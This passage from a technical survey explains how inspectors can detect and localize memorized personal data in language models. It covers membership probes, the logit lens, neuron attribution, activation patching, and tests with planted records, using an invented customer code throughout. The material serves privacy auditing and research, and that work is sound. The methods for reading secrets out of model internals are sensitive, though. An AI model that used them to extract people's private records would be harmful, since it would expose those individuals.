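Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, measured the gain directly. They averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens of a text and trained one probe per layer to tell training texts from others. Their benchmark comes in versions that differ in how much wording the non-members may share with the training data. For a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, the AUCs of the loss and of the best layer's probe were:

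| Texts | Loss, close match | Probe, close match | Loss, loose match | Probe, loose match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GitHub (mostly code) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

When the groups match closely, the probe adds 0.05 to 0.09, and part of this may come from reporting the best of many layers. On PubMed, its AUC rises from 0.58 to 0.98 on the same model because the non-members are less like the members. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark that divides texts by date, has the same weakness. The probe reaches 0.99 on it, but simple rules that use only the text reach 0.987.

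These comparisons also understate how well the loss can detect memorization of a single record. Suppose Ada Renner's letter has 200 tokens with an average loss of 3, and memorization raises the probability of each digit of her six-digit code from 0.1 to 0.9. The letter's average loss falls by only 0.07, far less than the ordinary variation between letters, even though the code becomes 531,441 times as probable. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) found that the choice of tokens can decide whether a secret is judged to be memorized. (In that paper, "probe" means an output test, not a classifier on activations.) In its case studies, the average loss over the first 20 tokens gave a different verdict from the loss over the whole secret or from a test of exact recall. Any internal signal for Ada Renner's code should therefore have to perform better than a comparison between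 the loss on the code's digits and the loss on decoys.

**Attention.** In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on attention weights. It uses the similarity between attention patterns in neighbouring layers, and how those patterns change when the researchers drop tokens, replace them or put unrelated text in front. On Pythia models, the version based on these changes had an average AUC of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.69 to 0.70 for perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). The gain looks much larger than LUMIA's, but the groups may again differ in wording. On GitHub, perplexity alone scored 0.86 to 0.88, about as high as the loss in LUMIA's loosely matched version. Training on a collection without duplicates also left the attention scores almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that removing duplicates is a weak defence, but the result would fit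 equally well with a classifier that recognises types of text.

Attention weights can help more in distinguishing recall from a correct guess, and Dentan and colleagues could usually use them to tell the two apart. For guessed passages, their classifiers relied most on the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6, where attention linked the continuation to similar wording earlier in the passage. For recalled passages, they relied most on the last layers, where each token drew on the few tokens just before it. The classifiers labelled 89% of recalled passages correctly and mistook 4% of non-memorized passages for recalled ones, a rate that would still cause many false alarms over a large corpus. Since the researchers defined a guess by rules about the text, an inspector could also apply those rules directly, without examining the network's internals.

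**Patterns across hidden states.** In *DeepMemory*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied an LSTM, an older type of network that updates a list of activations, called its hidden state, at each word. They simplified these states, grouped similar ones into clusters and counted how often memorized sequences passed through each cluster. If 100 of the 300 sequences that reach a cluster are memorized, the cluster gets a memorization probability of 1/3. To score a new sentence, they multiplied these probabilities by the probabilities of moving from each cluster to the next.

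The method's AUC averaged 0.73 across three datasets and ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 92% of the sequences that were in the training data, but most of the sequences it flagged were not in that data. The researchers compared the method with random scores but not with the loss, so it is unknown whether it improves on the loss. In their one test with a secret, they planted "the credit number is 281265017", and the method ranked the true number above the alternatives they tried. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues that inspired this test, the loss alone did the same. In *The Vulnerability of Data Protection and Trustworthy Content Generation in AI Models*, Zhu (2025) later used membership tests to measure privacy risks in large language models, and applied similar cluster models to detect false statements.

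In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights slightly instead of changing the text. For a question and its answer, they record the loss, the answer's logit (its score before softmax) and the last layer's activations, projected onto one random direction. They then take a single training step that makes the answer less probable and measure the same three quantities again. A logistic regression combines these six values with the overall change in activations to produce a membership score. They expect the internal features of memorized answers to respond differently to the step because training has made those answers more stable. On average, the normalised change along the random direction was 0.33 for members (examples in the training data) and 0.51 for non-members, while the change in loss was almost equal (0.302 and 0.300).

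The AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for perplexity and 0.82 to 0.90 for Min-K%, a test based on token probabilities. But most of the information was present before the step. On one Llama model, excluding all measurements taken after the step lowered the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.95.

The choice of non-members raises a bigger doubt. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the members, which were correct answers. The non-members were either facts from after the models' original training or plausible wrong answers. A classifier could score well by detecting wrong or unfamiliar answers, and running it on the models before fine-tuning would show whether it does. The published procedure also measures only the first token of each answer. For Ada Renner's code that token is 5, and if all the company's codes begin with 59, the result would not show whether the model had memorized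 hers. An inspector would have to repeat the test at the later digits and compare them with decoys.

### The logit lens

A trained classifier can always learn an irrelevant difference between its two groups. The logit lens avoids this risk because it needs no training. It applies the network's final step, which converts the residual stream into token scores, after an earlier layer. This gives the probabilities the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

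This can reveal a value that the final output hides. Suppose an inspector enters "The customer code of Ada Renner is 59" and reads the probability of the next correct digit, 3, at several layers. The inspector then repeats the reading with other customers' names. In an invented model with 24 layers, the results might be:

| After layer | Probability of 3, Ada Renner | Probability of 3, other names |
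|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 24 (output) | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The output shows almost no sign of the code, but after layer 20 the network strongly favours the correct digit, and only for her name. Training a model to refuse requests for customer data could produce this pattern if it mainly changed the last layers. The same reading is also useful after an attempt to delete a record.

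*Reason to Rote* (2025) uses the logit lens to test whether a model still computes the correct answer when it gives a wrong one it has memorized. The researchers trained models on tasks such as four-digit addition, using examples that included wrong answers, which the models memorized. They then tried to read the correct answer from each layer while a model was producing the memorized wrong one. If recall bypassed the calculation completely, the correct answer should not have been readable at any layer. As a check, they also trained linear probes to predict the answer from the same activations.

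A second method of this kind is worthwhile because the logit lens can miss information. Early layers may represent a digit in a form that the final conversion doesn't translate, so a chance-level reading does not show that the code is absent. The lens can also produce false positives, because there are only ten digits and one of dozens of layers may favour the right digit by luck. The inspector should choose the layer using other records, or require that the whole code stands out against decoys and other names.

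### What a positive reading means

Suppose the company has trained a probe on canaries, and the inspector runs Ada Renner's letter through the model 100 times, once with her real code, 593027, and 99 times with decoys that differ from it at the third digit. The probe's score at the digits is highest for the real code. If the probe could not tell the real code from a decoy, this would happen one time in 100. When the inspector replaces her name with another customer's, the score drops to the decoys' level. This is good evidence that the model recalls the code while it processes this letter. If the real code already had the lowest loss, the probe result mainly helps to rule out that the model was guessing.

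The inspector had to supply the letter and the code to obtain the reading. The logit lens produces the digits itself, but the inspector must still supply Ada Renner's name and a sentence that triggers the recall. Neither method would reveal the code of a customer the inspector did not think to test.

A positive reading also doesn't show where the network stores the record. The layer 10 neuron that Slonski found responds to speeches, licences and Bible passages, so it cannot by itself store the words of any of them.

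## Tracing a known record to neurons and weights

Suppose the inspector has good evidence that the model recalls the code 593027 when it reads Ada Renner's name, and now wants to find the parts of the network that this recall depends on. Researchers call this localization. It requires the record, a prompt that triggers the recall, and a quantity to measure, usually the code's probability or log probability. The inspector changes activations or weights, or calculates what a small change would do, and ranks parts of the network by their effect on that quantity.

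Depending on the method, tracing produces a ranked list of neurons, attention heads, weights or layers. Some parts will rank highest even if no small group of them stores the record, so a short list may only mean that the inspector cut the ranking off early.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much a quantity responds to a slight change in a number inside the network. One backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, gives the gradient of the code's probability with respect to every neuron's activation. These gradients can mislead, because a neuron's influence may level off before its activation reaches its actual value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on Ada Renner's sentence, and the inspector measures the gradient at four points on the way up from zero:

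| Activation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the code's probability | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Judged by the gradient at 2.0, the neuron hardly matters. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the whole path. For a neuron n with actual activation β,

Att(n) = β ∫₀¹ ∂P(code | prompt, n = αβ)/∂n dα ≈ (β/m) × Σⱼ ∂P(code | prompt, n = jβ/m)/∂n, for j = 1 to m

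With the four invented values, the score is (2.0/4) × 0.66 = 0.33. If only this neuron varies, the integral equals the fall in probability from switching the neuron off, so a code with a probability of 53% would drop to about 20%. The inspector could measure that fall directly, but would need a separate run for each neuron. The gradient method saves time when the inspector scales all the neurons in a layer together, because each backward pass then covers all of them. The scores then divide up the effect of switching off the whole layer, so a neuron's score may not match the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

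Earlier work had used the method to find "knowledge neurons" for facts, one token at a time. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, applied it to personal data, using 20 steps. A phone number has many tokens, so they combined the gradients for all of them into one score. When several sentences contain personal data, they find the highest-scoring neurons for each sentence. The neurons that appear for the most sentences count as privacy neurons, meaning neurons that contribute to the output of personal data.

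They tested this on BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words, after fine-tuning it on emails from the energy company Enron. Switching off 200 of its 36,864 MLP neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 memorized phone numbers from 15.5 to 9.8 bits. Switching off knowledge neurons instead lowered it to 10.8 bits. Switching off 200 random neurons lowered it to 12.5 bits, so random damage accounts for just over half of the first reduction.

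The neurons also depended on the wording of the prompt. Exposure fell from 12.5 to 9.8 bits with "Contact me at", the phrase that introduced the numbers in the training emails, but only from 13.4 to 13.0 with "My phone number is". An inspector who traces Ada Renner's code through one sentence should repeat the trace with others, such as the invoice's "Renner, A.".

The search took under two hours for 20 phone numbers and 17.6 hours for 1,000. With 1,000 numbers, switching off 2,000 neurons reduced exposure only from 8.3 to 8.0 bits.

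Neurons can also be scored without gradients, which takes less computation. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each neuron's activation by the amount its output vector adds to the score of the correct token. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and its output vector raises the score of the digit 3 by 0.4 per unit, it contributes 0.8. One forward run supplies every activation. They used this method on facts, in models with 6 to 8 billion weights. The calculation covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it can miss an early neuron that responds to "Renner" and acts through later layers.

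### Learned masks

A model's recall may depend on combinations of neurons, which scoring each neuron separately can miss. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) attach a switch to every neuron and train all the switches together while keeping the model's weights fixed. A switch set to 1 leaves its neuron unchanged, and a switch set to 0 turns it off. Gradients cannot pass through a hard on/off choice, so the researchers use a smooth random approximation whose values are almost always 0 or 1.

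For Ada Renner's code, training would alternate between minimizing two quantities:

- ln P(593027 | prompt) + η × (share of neurons off), which makes the code less probable
- −ln P(other text) + η × (share of neurons off), which keeps other text probable

The constant η sets the price of switching off a neuron. Lowering it lets the mask grow.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights on the Enron emails and on judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Switching off about 3.5% of neurons brought accuracy on personal data in the judgments close to zero. Accuracy on other text began to fall once they switched off more than 2%, so some of the selected neurons also served other purposes. With the set of neurons they finally chose to switch off, the larger model's accuracy on personal data in the judgments fell from 63.3% to 20.0%, and its accuracy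 on other text fell from 80.0% to 74.7%.

The selected neurons were spread across all layers in similar proportions, mostly in the MLPs. Masks for two separate sets of dates selected largely the same neurons, while masks for different categories of data shared fewer. This suggests that the masks find neurons for writing dates or names in general, more than neurons for one person's record. A mask trained on many customer codes would probably have the same problem.

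If the inspector trains the mask on Ada Renner's code alone, many different masks might succeed, because there are a hundred thousand switches and only six digits to suppress. To narrow the choice, the inspector can include other customers' codes in the text that the model must still predict, then train the mask several times from different starting points and see which neurons recur. Each mask needs many passes over the data, and Chen and colleagues did not try the method on very large models.

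### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching copies part of one run into another. To trace the third digit of the code, the inspector would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The customer code of Ada Renner is 59" and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the same sentence with another customer's name of the same length in tokens. This is the corrupted run.
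3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at one place in the network insert the activation from the clean run. Let the network compute everything after that place as usual.
4. Measure how far the probability of the digit 3 recovers.

The recovered share is

(P patched − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

Suppose the digit has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted one. If inserting the clean run's residual stream of layer 12 at the last token of the name raises the probability to 0.45, the insertion recovers 0.35/0.50, or 70%, of the difference. The stream there carries most of the information that distinguishes her from the other customer. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one instead tests whether the network depends on the information at that place or can also get it elsewhere.

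Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the name's vectors instead of replacing the name. ROME and several later fact-editing methods use it to choose which modules to change. Pan and colleagues criticise it for following the subject of a fact and neglecting the relation. In their example, after an edit changes the next host city of the Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the model also answers "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Games.

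The same could happen with a customer. Swapping Ada Renner's name for another reveals everything the network uses to tell her from other people, including what it uses to recall her address. The inspector should add a second comparison that keeps her name and replaces "customer code" with "postal code". Components that matter in both comparisons are better candidates for storing her customer code.

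A network may well have neurons dedicated to a particular name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells", neurons in early MLP layers that respond selectively to one entity. The method ranks neurons by how consistently they respond to differently worded prompts about that entity. Some also respond to its aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. The researchers found candidates in all seven models they tested, but intervening on these neurons had clear effects only in Qwen2.5-7B. If a model had such a neuron for Ada Renner, switching it off might suppress her code even if the neuron stored none of its digits.

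Patching gives causal evidence at the price of many runs. A model with 24 layers and a sentence of ten tokens requires 240 runs to test each layer at each position. Testing the 131,072 MLP neurons of Pythia 1B one at a time would take that many runs for each position. A common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all the effects from gradients:

effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

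This method needs only a clean run, a corrupted run and a backward pass. Like any calculation from a single gradient, it is inaccurate when a component's influence levels off, so some versions average the gradients over several steps between the two runs. This is integrated gradients, starting from the other customer's activation instead of zero.

In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) used such a version to trace names, locations and nationalities or ethnic groups in models fine-tuned on European Court of Human Rights cases. For each type of detail, they took 1,000 passages and replaced the real detail with another of the same type, such as "Berlin" with "New York". The method scored attention heads and the connections between components, which together form a "circuit". The circuits reproduced more than 75% of the difference that the real details made to the models' performance.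 The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion weights, because searching for circuits in large models takes too much computing time.

Circuits for different types of data shared 54% to 96% of their heads but only 23% to 50% of their connections. An inspector who records only heads could therefore mistake one type for another. The circuits are also averages across 1,000 passages, so they describe how a model produces names or places in general. To trace Ada Renner's code, an inspector would need pairs of prompts about her alone and, for comparison, pairs about customers whose letters the company held out of training.

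### Gradients of the weights

Activations exist only while the model processes an input, so a stored record must lie in the weights. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) therefore computed gradients for the weights in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They identified 442 passages whose last 50 tokens GPT-Neo 125M reproduced exactly from the first 50. They scored each matrix in each layer by its largest absolute gradient of the loss.

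For Ada Renner's code, the inspector would compute the loss on the six digits, run one backward pass and rank the weights. The overall size of the gradients is a poor measure of memorization, because the gradient at the correct digit's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that digit. At that point, the gradient for a digit with a probability of 0.9 is one-ninth as large as for one with a probability of 0.1, even though the model has memorized the first digit better. The distribution of gradients across the network is more informative. In Stoehr and colleagues' model, memorized passages had smaller gradients overall but a larger share of them in the lower layers.

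To find weights specific to memorized text, researchers tried to raise the loss on memorized passages while leaving predictions on other passages unchanged. They selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for this combined objective and trained only those for ten steps. The model forgot more of the memorized passages than when they trained all the weights, and its continuations of other passages changed less. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not produce this result.

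That comparison is good evidence that changing the selected weights disrupts memorized text efficiently, but weaker evidence that the model uses those weights only for that text. A penalty for departing from the original predictions has zero slope at the original weights, so it takes effect only once training has begun and cannot influence the initial ranking. Weights that the model uses for all kinds of text can therefore rank high. The inspector could correct for this by computing the same ranking for other customers' letters and looking for weights that stand out only for hers.

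The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 scored highest in both versions of the analysis. This head attends mainly to rare words, and its attention to a token has a correlation of −0.97 with the token's frequency. Rare words also affect the output. In one passage, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the model began to write, reduced the number of correctly reproduced tokens by 45 out of 50. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest. In Ada Renner's letter, "Renner" is probably such a word, and a head that attends to it could score highly even if the digits depend on weights elsewhere. The researchers' activation patching pointed to different components.

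### Neurons shared between languages

A user might ask in German about personal data that a model learned from English text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 4,434 English texts about invented people, with their jobs, phone numbers and email addresses. They then asked the models about these people in English, Chinese, Spanish, German, Japanese and French. The models revealed details in the other five languages as well as in English.

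The researchers scored neurons with integrated gradients. A neuron counted as active for a prompt if its score exceeded 10% of the highest score, and as a privacy neuron for a language if it was active in more than half of that language's prompts. Neurons that qualified in all six languages formed the universal set, and the others formed the language-specific sets. To measure the effect of switching off each set, they used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank over the tokens of the correct answer and equals 1 if the model always ranks the correct token first. They ran this test on the records most at risk:

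| Neurons switched off | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 0.627 | 0.685 |
| Universal set | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.576 |
| Set for the language of the question | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.604 |
| Set for another language | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.655 |
| Random neurons | 0.580 | 0.613 | 0.634 |

The universal set has the largest effect, but it is also several times larger than the others. In Llama 3.1 8B it contains 1,754 neurons, compared with 327 to 412 for each language. Per neuron, the set for the question's own language has about 1.4 to 3.5 times the effect of the universal set in all three models.

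The results for random neurons are another reason for caution. In Llama 3.2 3B, switching off random neurons had more effect than switching off the set for another language. A separate experiment compared equal numbers of selected and random neurons. Switching off the selected ones usually had more effect, but when the researchers switched off 2,000 neurons in Qwen2.5 and asked in Japanese, the score fell from 0.607 to 0.562 with random neurons and only to 0.583 with selected ones.

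Even so, tracing a record in one language is not enough. Neurons that Dong and colleagues located with the DEPN method on English text reduced the score by 23.2% for English questions but by only 10.0% to 13.8% for the other languages. An inspector should trace Ada Renner's code with both the English prompt and the German prompt "Die Kundennummer von Ada Renner lautet", then compare the two lists of neurons.

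### A search in an image model

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. They can memorize photographs, including pictures of people. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched Stable Diffusion v1.4 for the neurons responsible, using 500 prompts known to trigger memorized images. They examined only the layers that bring the text prompt into the image computation.

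A model normally produces a different image from each random starting pattern, but for a memorized prompt it keeps heading towards the same one. NeMo measures how similar the first denoising steps are across ten starting patterns. If the similarity exceeds 0.428, a threshold set with 50,000 other prompts, the prompt counts as memorized. The search then has two stages:

1. Switch off every neuron whose activation is at least five standard deviations from its average on ordinary prompts. If the similarity stays too high, lower this limit in steps of 0.25 and add the most active neurons in each layer, until the similarity falls below the threshold.
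2. Switch the neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one by one. Discard those whose return does not bring the memorized image back.

The search selected a median of 4 neurons for exact copies and 21 for images that repeated only a composition. Without the second stage, the medians were 26.5 and 674.5. For 28 prompts, a single neuron was enough. For exact copies, switching off the selected neurons reduced the similarity to the original photograph from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.80. Values above about 0.7 indicate a copy. The search calculates no gradients, so it also works on machines with limited computing resources.

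Two of the neurons accounted for 17% of the exactly memorized prompts. One was associated with images of people and the other with podcast covers, so a neuron isn't necessarily specific to one image just because switching it off stops that image from appearing. Hintersdorf and colleagues think that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) later showed that other inputs could still bring back nearly all the images.

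The procedure would transfer to text. An inspector could record each neuron's usual activation on other customers' letters, switch off those that respond unusually to Ada Renner's, and restore them one by one while watching the probability of her code. This search can find neurons that testing one at a time would miss. If two neurons can each sustain the recall alone, switching off either one changes nothing, but the search lists both because restoring either brings the code back. If the recall needs both neurons together, however, the search lists only the one it restores last. Switching off the listed neurons is therefore enough to block the recall, but the list may omit others that contribute.

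### Choosing a method

| Method | What it returns | Main requirement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Ranked neurons | The record and a prompt | About 20 backward passes for each group of neurons scaled together |
| Learned mask | A set of neurons | The record and other text to preserve | A training run |
| Activation patching | Layers, positions, heads or neurons | Matched prompts | One run per place tested |
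| Attribution patching | Ranked heads and connections | Matched prompts | A few runs in total |
| Weight gradients | Ranked weights | The record and comparison texts | One backward pass per text |
| Search by switching off (NeMo) | A small set of neurons | Normal activations from other inputs | Many forward runs |

Gradient methods are the fastest way to cover a whole network, and weight gradients have the finest resolution. These methods estimate an effect from small changes, so the inspector still has to make the actual change to check the estimate. Patching and switching neurons off measure an effect directly. Patching usually disturbs the network less because it inserts activations that the network itself produced, while switching a neuron off sets its activation to zero, a value that may never occur in normal use.

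To trace Ada Renner's code, the inspector could first patch whole layers at each position, which takes a few hundred runs. Integrated gradients could then rank the neurons in the layers where patching had an effect, and a search like NeMo's could narrow the top fifty to the few whose deactivation blocks the recall. This order runs the compute-heavy measurements only where the lighter ones have found an effect, but it will miss a neuron whose layer shows little effect when patched alone.

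Published results disagree about which layers are likely to store the record. After six passes through the training data, about 80% of the privacy neurons in Wu and colleagues' BERT model were in the top three of its 12 layers, and Dong and colleagues also found most of theirs near the output. Chen and colleagues found them in all layers, while Stoehr and colleagues' gradients pointed to the lower ones. Dentan and colleagues note a similar conflict in research on long memorized passages, and argue that a whole paragraph isn't stored in one place because its recall depends on many triggers. A six-digit code is much shorter, but recalling it still requires the network to recognise a name and write several digits. Early layers may do more of the recognising and late layers more of the writing, so two methods could return different neurons for Ada Renner's code and both be partly right.

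## Testing whether the located parts really hold the record

Switching off the top-ranked neurons will often make Ada Renner's code less probable, but this doesn't prove that they hold it. The change may have damaged the network's ability to write any long number correctly, or the neurons may help to write every customer's code. To rule these out, an inspector has to make comparable changes elsewhere in the network and measure the effect on other people's records. It also helps to know how well localization methods find records that researchers have planted in known locations.

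### Why a fall in leakage is weak evidence

A memorized code is easy to disrupt because the model has to get every digit right. If a disturbance lowers the probability of each digit of 593027 from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability of the whole code falls from 53% to 4.7%, so an inspector who counts how often the code appears in sampled outputs would report a 91% drop in leakage. But the correct digit is still the most probable at every step, so greedy decoding would still produce the whole code.

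Almost any strong disturbance to a model's activations can make it reproduce less memorized text. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked a Gemma chat model with 9 billion weights for the opening lines of 40 well-known books. While the model wrote, they added a direction to its activations, taken from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features. In each of 100 runs, they picked the layer, feature and strength at random. When the strength exceeded about 50 on a scale from −100 to 100, the model reproduced much less of the true text, whichever layer they had picked. No particular feature stood out. With a feature for cats, the model answered a request for the opening of a Harry Potter book with remarks about the word "meow".

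Suri and colleagues recommend moderate steering in late layers to reduce memorization. But their result also shows that inspectors can't assume a feature stores a text because steering it disrupts recitation, since the cat feature is very unlikely to store Harry Potter. Steering also harmed other writing. On a paraphrasing task, a standard score for similarity to the reference text fell from 33.6 to 21.9 when they steered the last of the three layers and to 13.9 when they steered the first.

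As a control, the inspector can switch off randomly chosen neurons and measure how much the code's probability falls. The control has to match the original test in the size of the disturbance as well as the number of neurons. Localization methods tend to pick neurons that are highly active on the prompt, whereas many randomly chosen neurons are almost inactive, so switching them off changes little. An inspector who compares twenty highly active neurons with twenty almost inactive ones will find a difference even if the active ones have nothing to do with Ada Renner. A fairer control uses random neurons from the same layers with similar activations.

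### Planting a record in chosen neurons

A random control shows whether the located neurons matter more than others. It doesn't show whether the method found the neurons that training changed, and in an ordinary model nobody knows which those are. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this problem by choosing the neurons themselves. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as a coronavirus variant, and models whose training data was older. For each sentence, they followed these steps:

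1. Pick a small random share of the MLP neurons across all layers.
2. Train only the output vectors of those neurons, with all other weights fixed, until the model has memorized the sentence.
3. Run a localization method on the new model and have it return a fixed percentage of the neurons in each layer.
4. Calculate the hit rate, the share of the chosen neurons that the method returned.

The company could do the same with an invented customer's code. In a model with 131,072 MLP neurons, it might train 131 of them on the code and then use a localization method to select the top 1% in each layer, or about 1,311 in all. A random selection of that size would include one or two of the 131. A method that finds 79 has a hit rate of 60%, which would be a good reason to trust its ranking for records of this form.

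Chang and colleagues tested five methods: a score based on activations, integrated gradients, switching off each neuron in turn, and two kinds of learned mask. All five could find the planted neurons to some extent, and a learned mask called Hard Concrete did best.

The researchers' second test used passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training, so the true location was unknown. They switched off the neurons that each method returned, then measured how much the model still reproduced of the target passage and of other memorized passages, which a precise method should leave intact. Hard Concrete was again the best method. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons it returned, or about 2,600, stopped the model from reproducing 57.7% of the target's tokens on average. None of the five methods could erase the target without also damaging other memorized passages.

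The two tests ranked the methods in the same order, which suggests that results with planted neurons apply at least partly to real memorization. But the planted test is probably easier, because its models learned one sentence at a time with nearly all their weights fixed. An ordinary model learns Ada Renner's code together with everything else, and later training keeps changing the same weights. The damage to other passages in the second test is more relevant to a privacy inspection, because an inspector can't call 2,600 neurons the location of one passage if they also affect several unrelated ones.

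### Personal data in known weights

In a larger experiment, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) planted personal data in language models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights while training them on ordinary text. It divided 1,200 synthetic people, with details such as email addresses, phone numbers and driver's license numbers, into six groups. It assigned each group a random 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap between groups, and left the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers out of the assignment. When a training text was about someone in a group, only that group's weights changed. Ordinary text, which made up more than half of the training data, changed all the weights.

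The groups could not be much smaller, because with 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorized enough of the personal data for the experiment. This shows that restricting where a model can store data also limits how much it memorizes. It doesn't show that one person's record needs millions of weights, since each group had to store many texts about 200 people.

Three of the six groups formed the forget set, which the unlearning methods were meant to remove, and the other three formed the retain set. The forget set's weights made up 15% of those available, so a method that changed weights at random would pick the right ones 15% of the time. For their precision score, the researchers instead used the AUC, which compares the forget set's weights with the rest, so chance is 0.5 however many weights the forget set has. They scored the weights in several ways, such as by how much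 each had changed or whether the change reversed what training on the personal data had done, and used each method's best result.

The researchers tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes MLP weights in layers identified by earlier research on stored facts. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less probable. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that could change only the weights known to hold the forget set. It used a simple method that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

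| Method | Precision, both models | Email tokens still correct, 1B model | Phone tokens still correct, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 39.4% |
| MemFlex | 0.500–0.501 | 36.8% | 1.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.512–0.516 | 17.7% | 1.7% |
| Oracle | 0.910–0.915 | 1.6% | 6.3% |

MemFlex and SimNPO suppressed the phone numbers even more thoroughly than the oracle did, although they changed the right weights at a rate close to chance. An output test therefore gives little evidence about where the numbers are stored.

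To test whether the data was gone, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, using data about people in neither set. They then asked for each of 100 deleted records 200 times and counted how many came back at least once. With email addresses, the AlphaEdit and MemFlex models revealed much of the forget set, the SimNPO model less, and the oracle's model the least. But with phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. Even MemFlex leaked nothing in one case, that of phone numbers in the 7B model. The advantage of knowing the location is therefore less certain for a record like Ada Renner's six-digit code.

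The oracle also did less damage to the 7B model's general knowledge. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by at most 1.5 percentage points, while SimNPO lowered it by 25 to 31.

These results don't show that the localization methods of the previous section perform at chance. The experiment scored where unlearning methods changed weights, which need not match a ranking of neurons. The planted weights were also scattered at random, so every layer and every large module contained about the same share of them, and a method couldn't improve its score by choosing certain layers. Precision was no better when the researchers measured it only within the modules that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change. In early trials, planting the data in whole neurons and attention heads led to similar memorization. Repeating the experiment that way would be a fairer test of methods that look for privacy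 neurons.

### SAE features for personal data

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers look for personal data in SAE features instead. An SAE approximates a layer's activations h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. For any given token, nearly all the z values are zero. If one feature were active only when the model recalled personal data, an inspector could remove it and leave the rest of the computation nearly unchanged.

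*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, PrivacyScalpel. It reportedly cut the rate at which models leaked email addresses from 5.15% to zero while preserving more than 99.4% of their performance. But PrivacyScalpel's evaluation did not establish whether the features were specific to personal data or the change had just made the models worse at writing email addresses.

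To test this kind of method, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 8 to 9 billion weights on synthetic medical notes. Each note ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They trained SAEs at three layers in each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and data type. For each combination, they looked at the features active near the personal data and chose the one whose removal most lowered the log probability of the true value. They chose the feature using 10 records and tested it on 50 others, each in nine formats.

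The intervention subtracts twice the feature's contribution, which reverses it instead of just removing it:

h′ = h − 2zd

The random control makes a change of the same size at the same tokens, but in a random direction r of length 1:

h′ = h − 2‖zd‖r

The selectivity ratio compares the two effects:

selectivity = |change in log probability, chosen feature| / |change in log probability, random direction|

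A ratio of 1 means the chosen feature has no more effect than a random disturbance of the same size. Lee and colleagues required a ratio of at least 5. They also summed log₂ of each true token's rank, because a token can lose probability and still be the model's first choice. A token ranked first adds 0 bits, and one ranked eighth adds 3.

Of the 36 combinations, 17 lowered the average log probability per token by at least 0.3. Only one of these also raised the rank total by at least 1 bit and had a selectivity of 5 or more on both measures. When the required selectivity was lowered to 2, three combinations met all the criteria.

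| Combination | Chosen feature | Random direction | Selectivity | Other SAE features with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 20, names | −2.805 | −7.524 | 0.37 | 20 of 20 |
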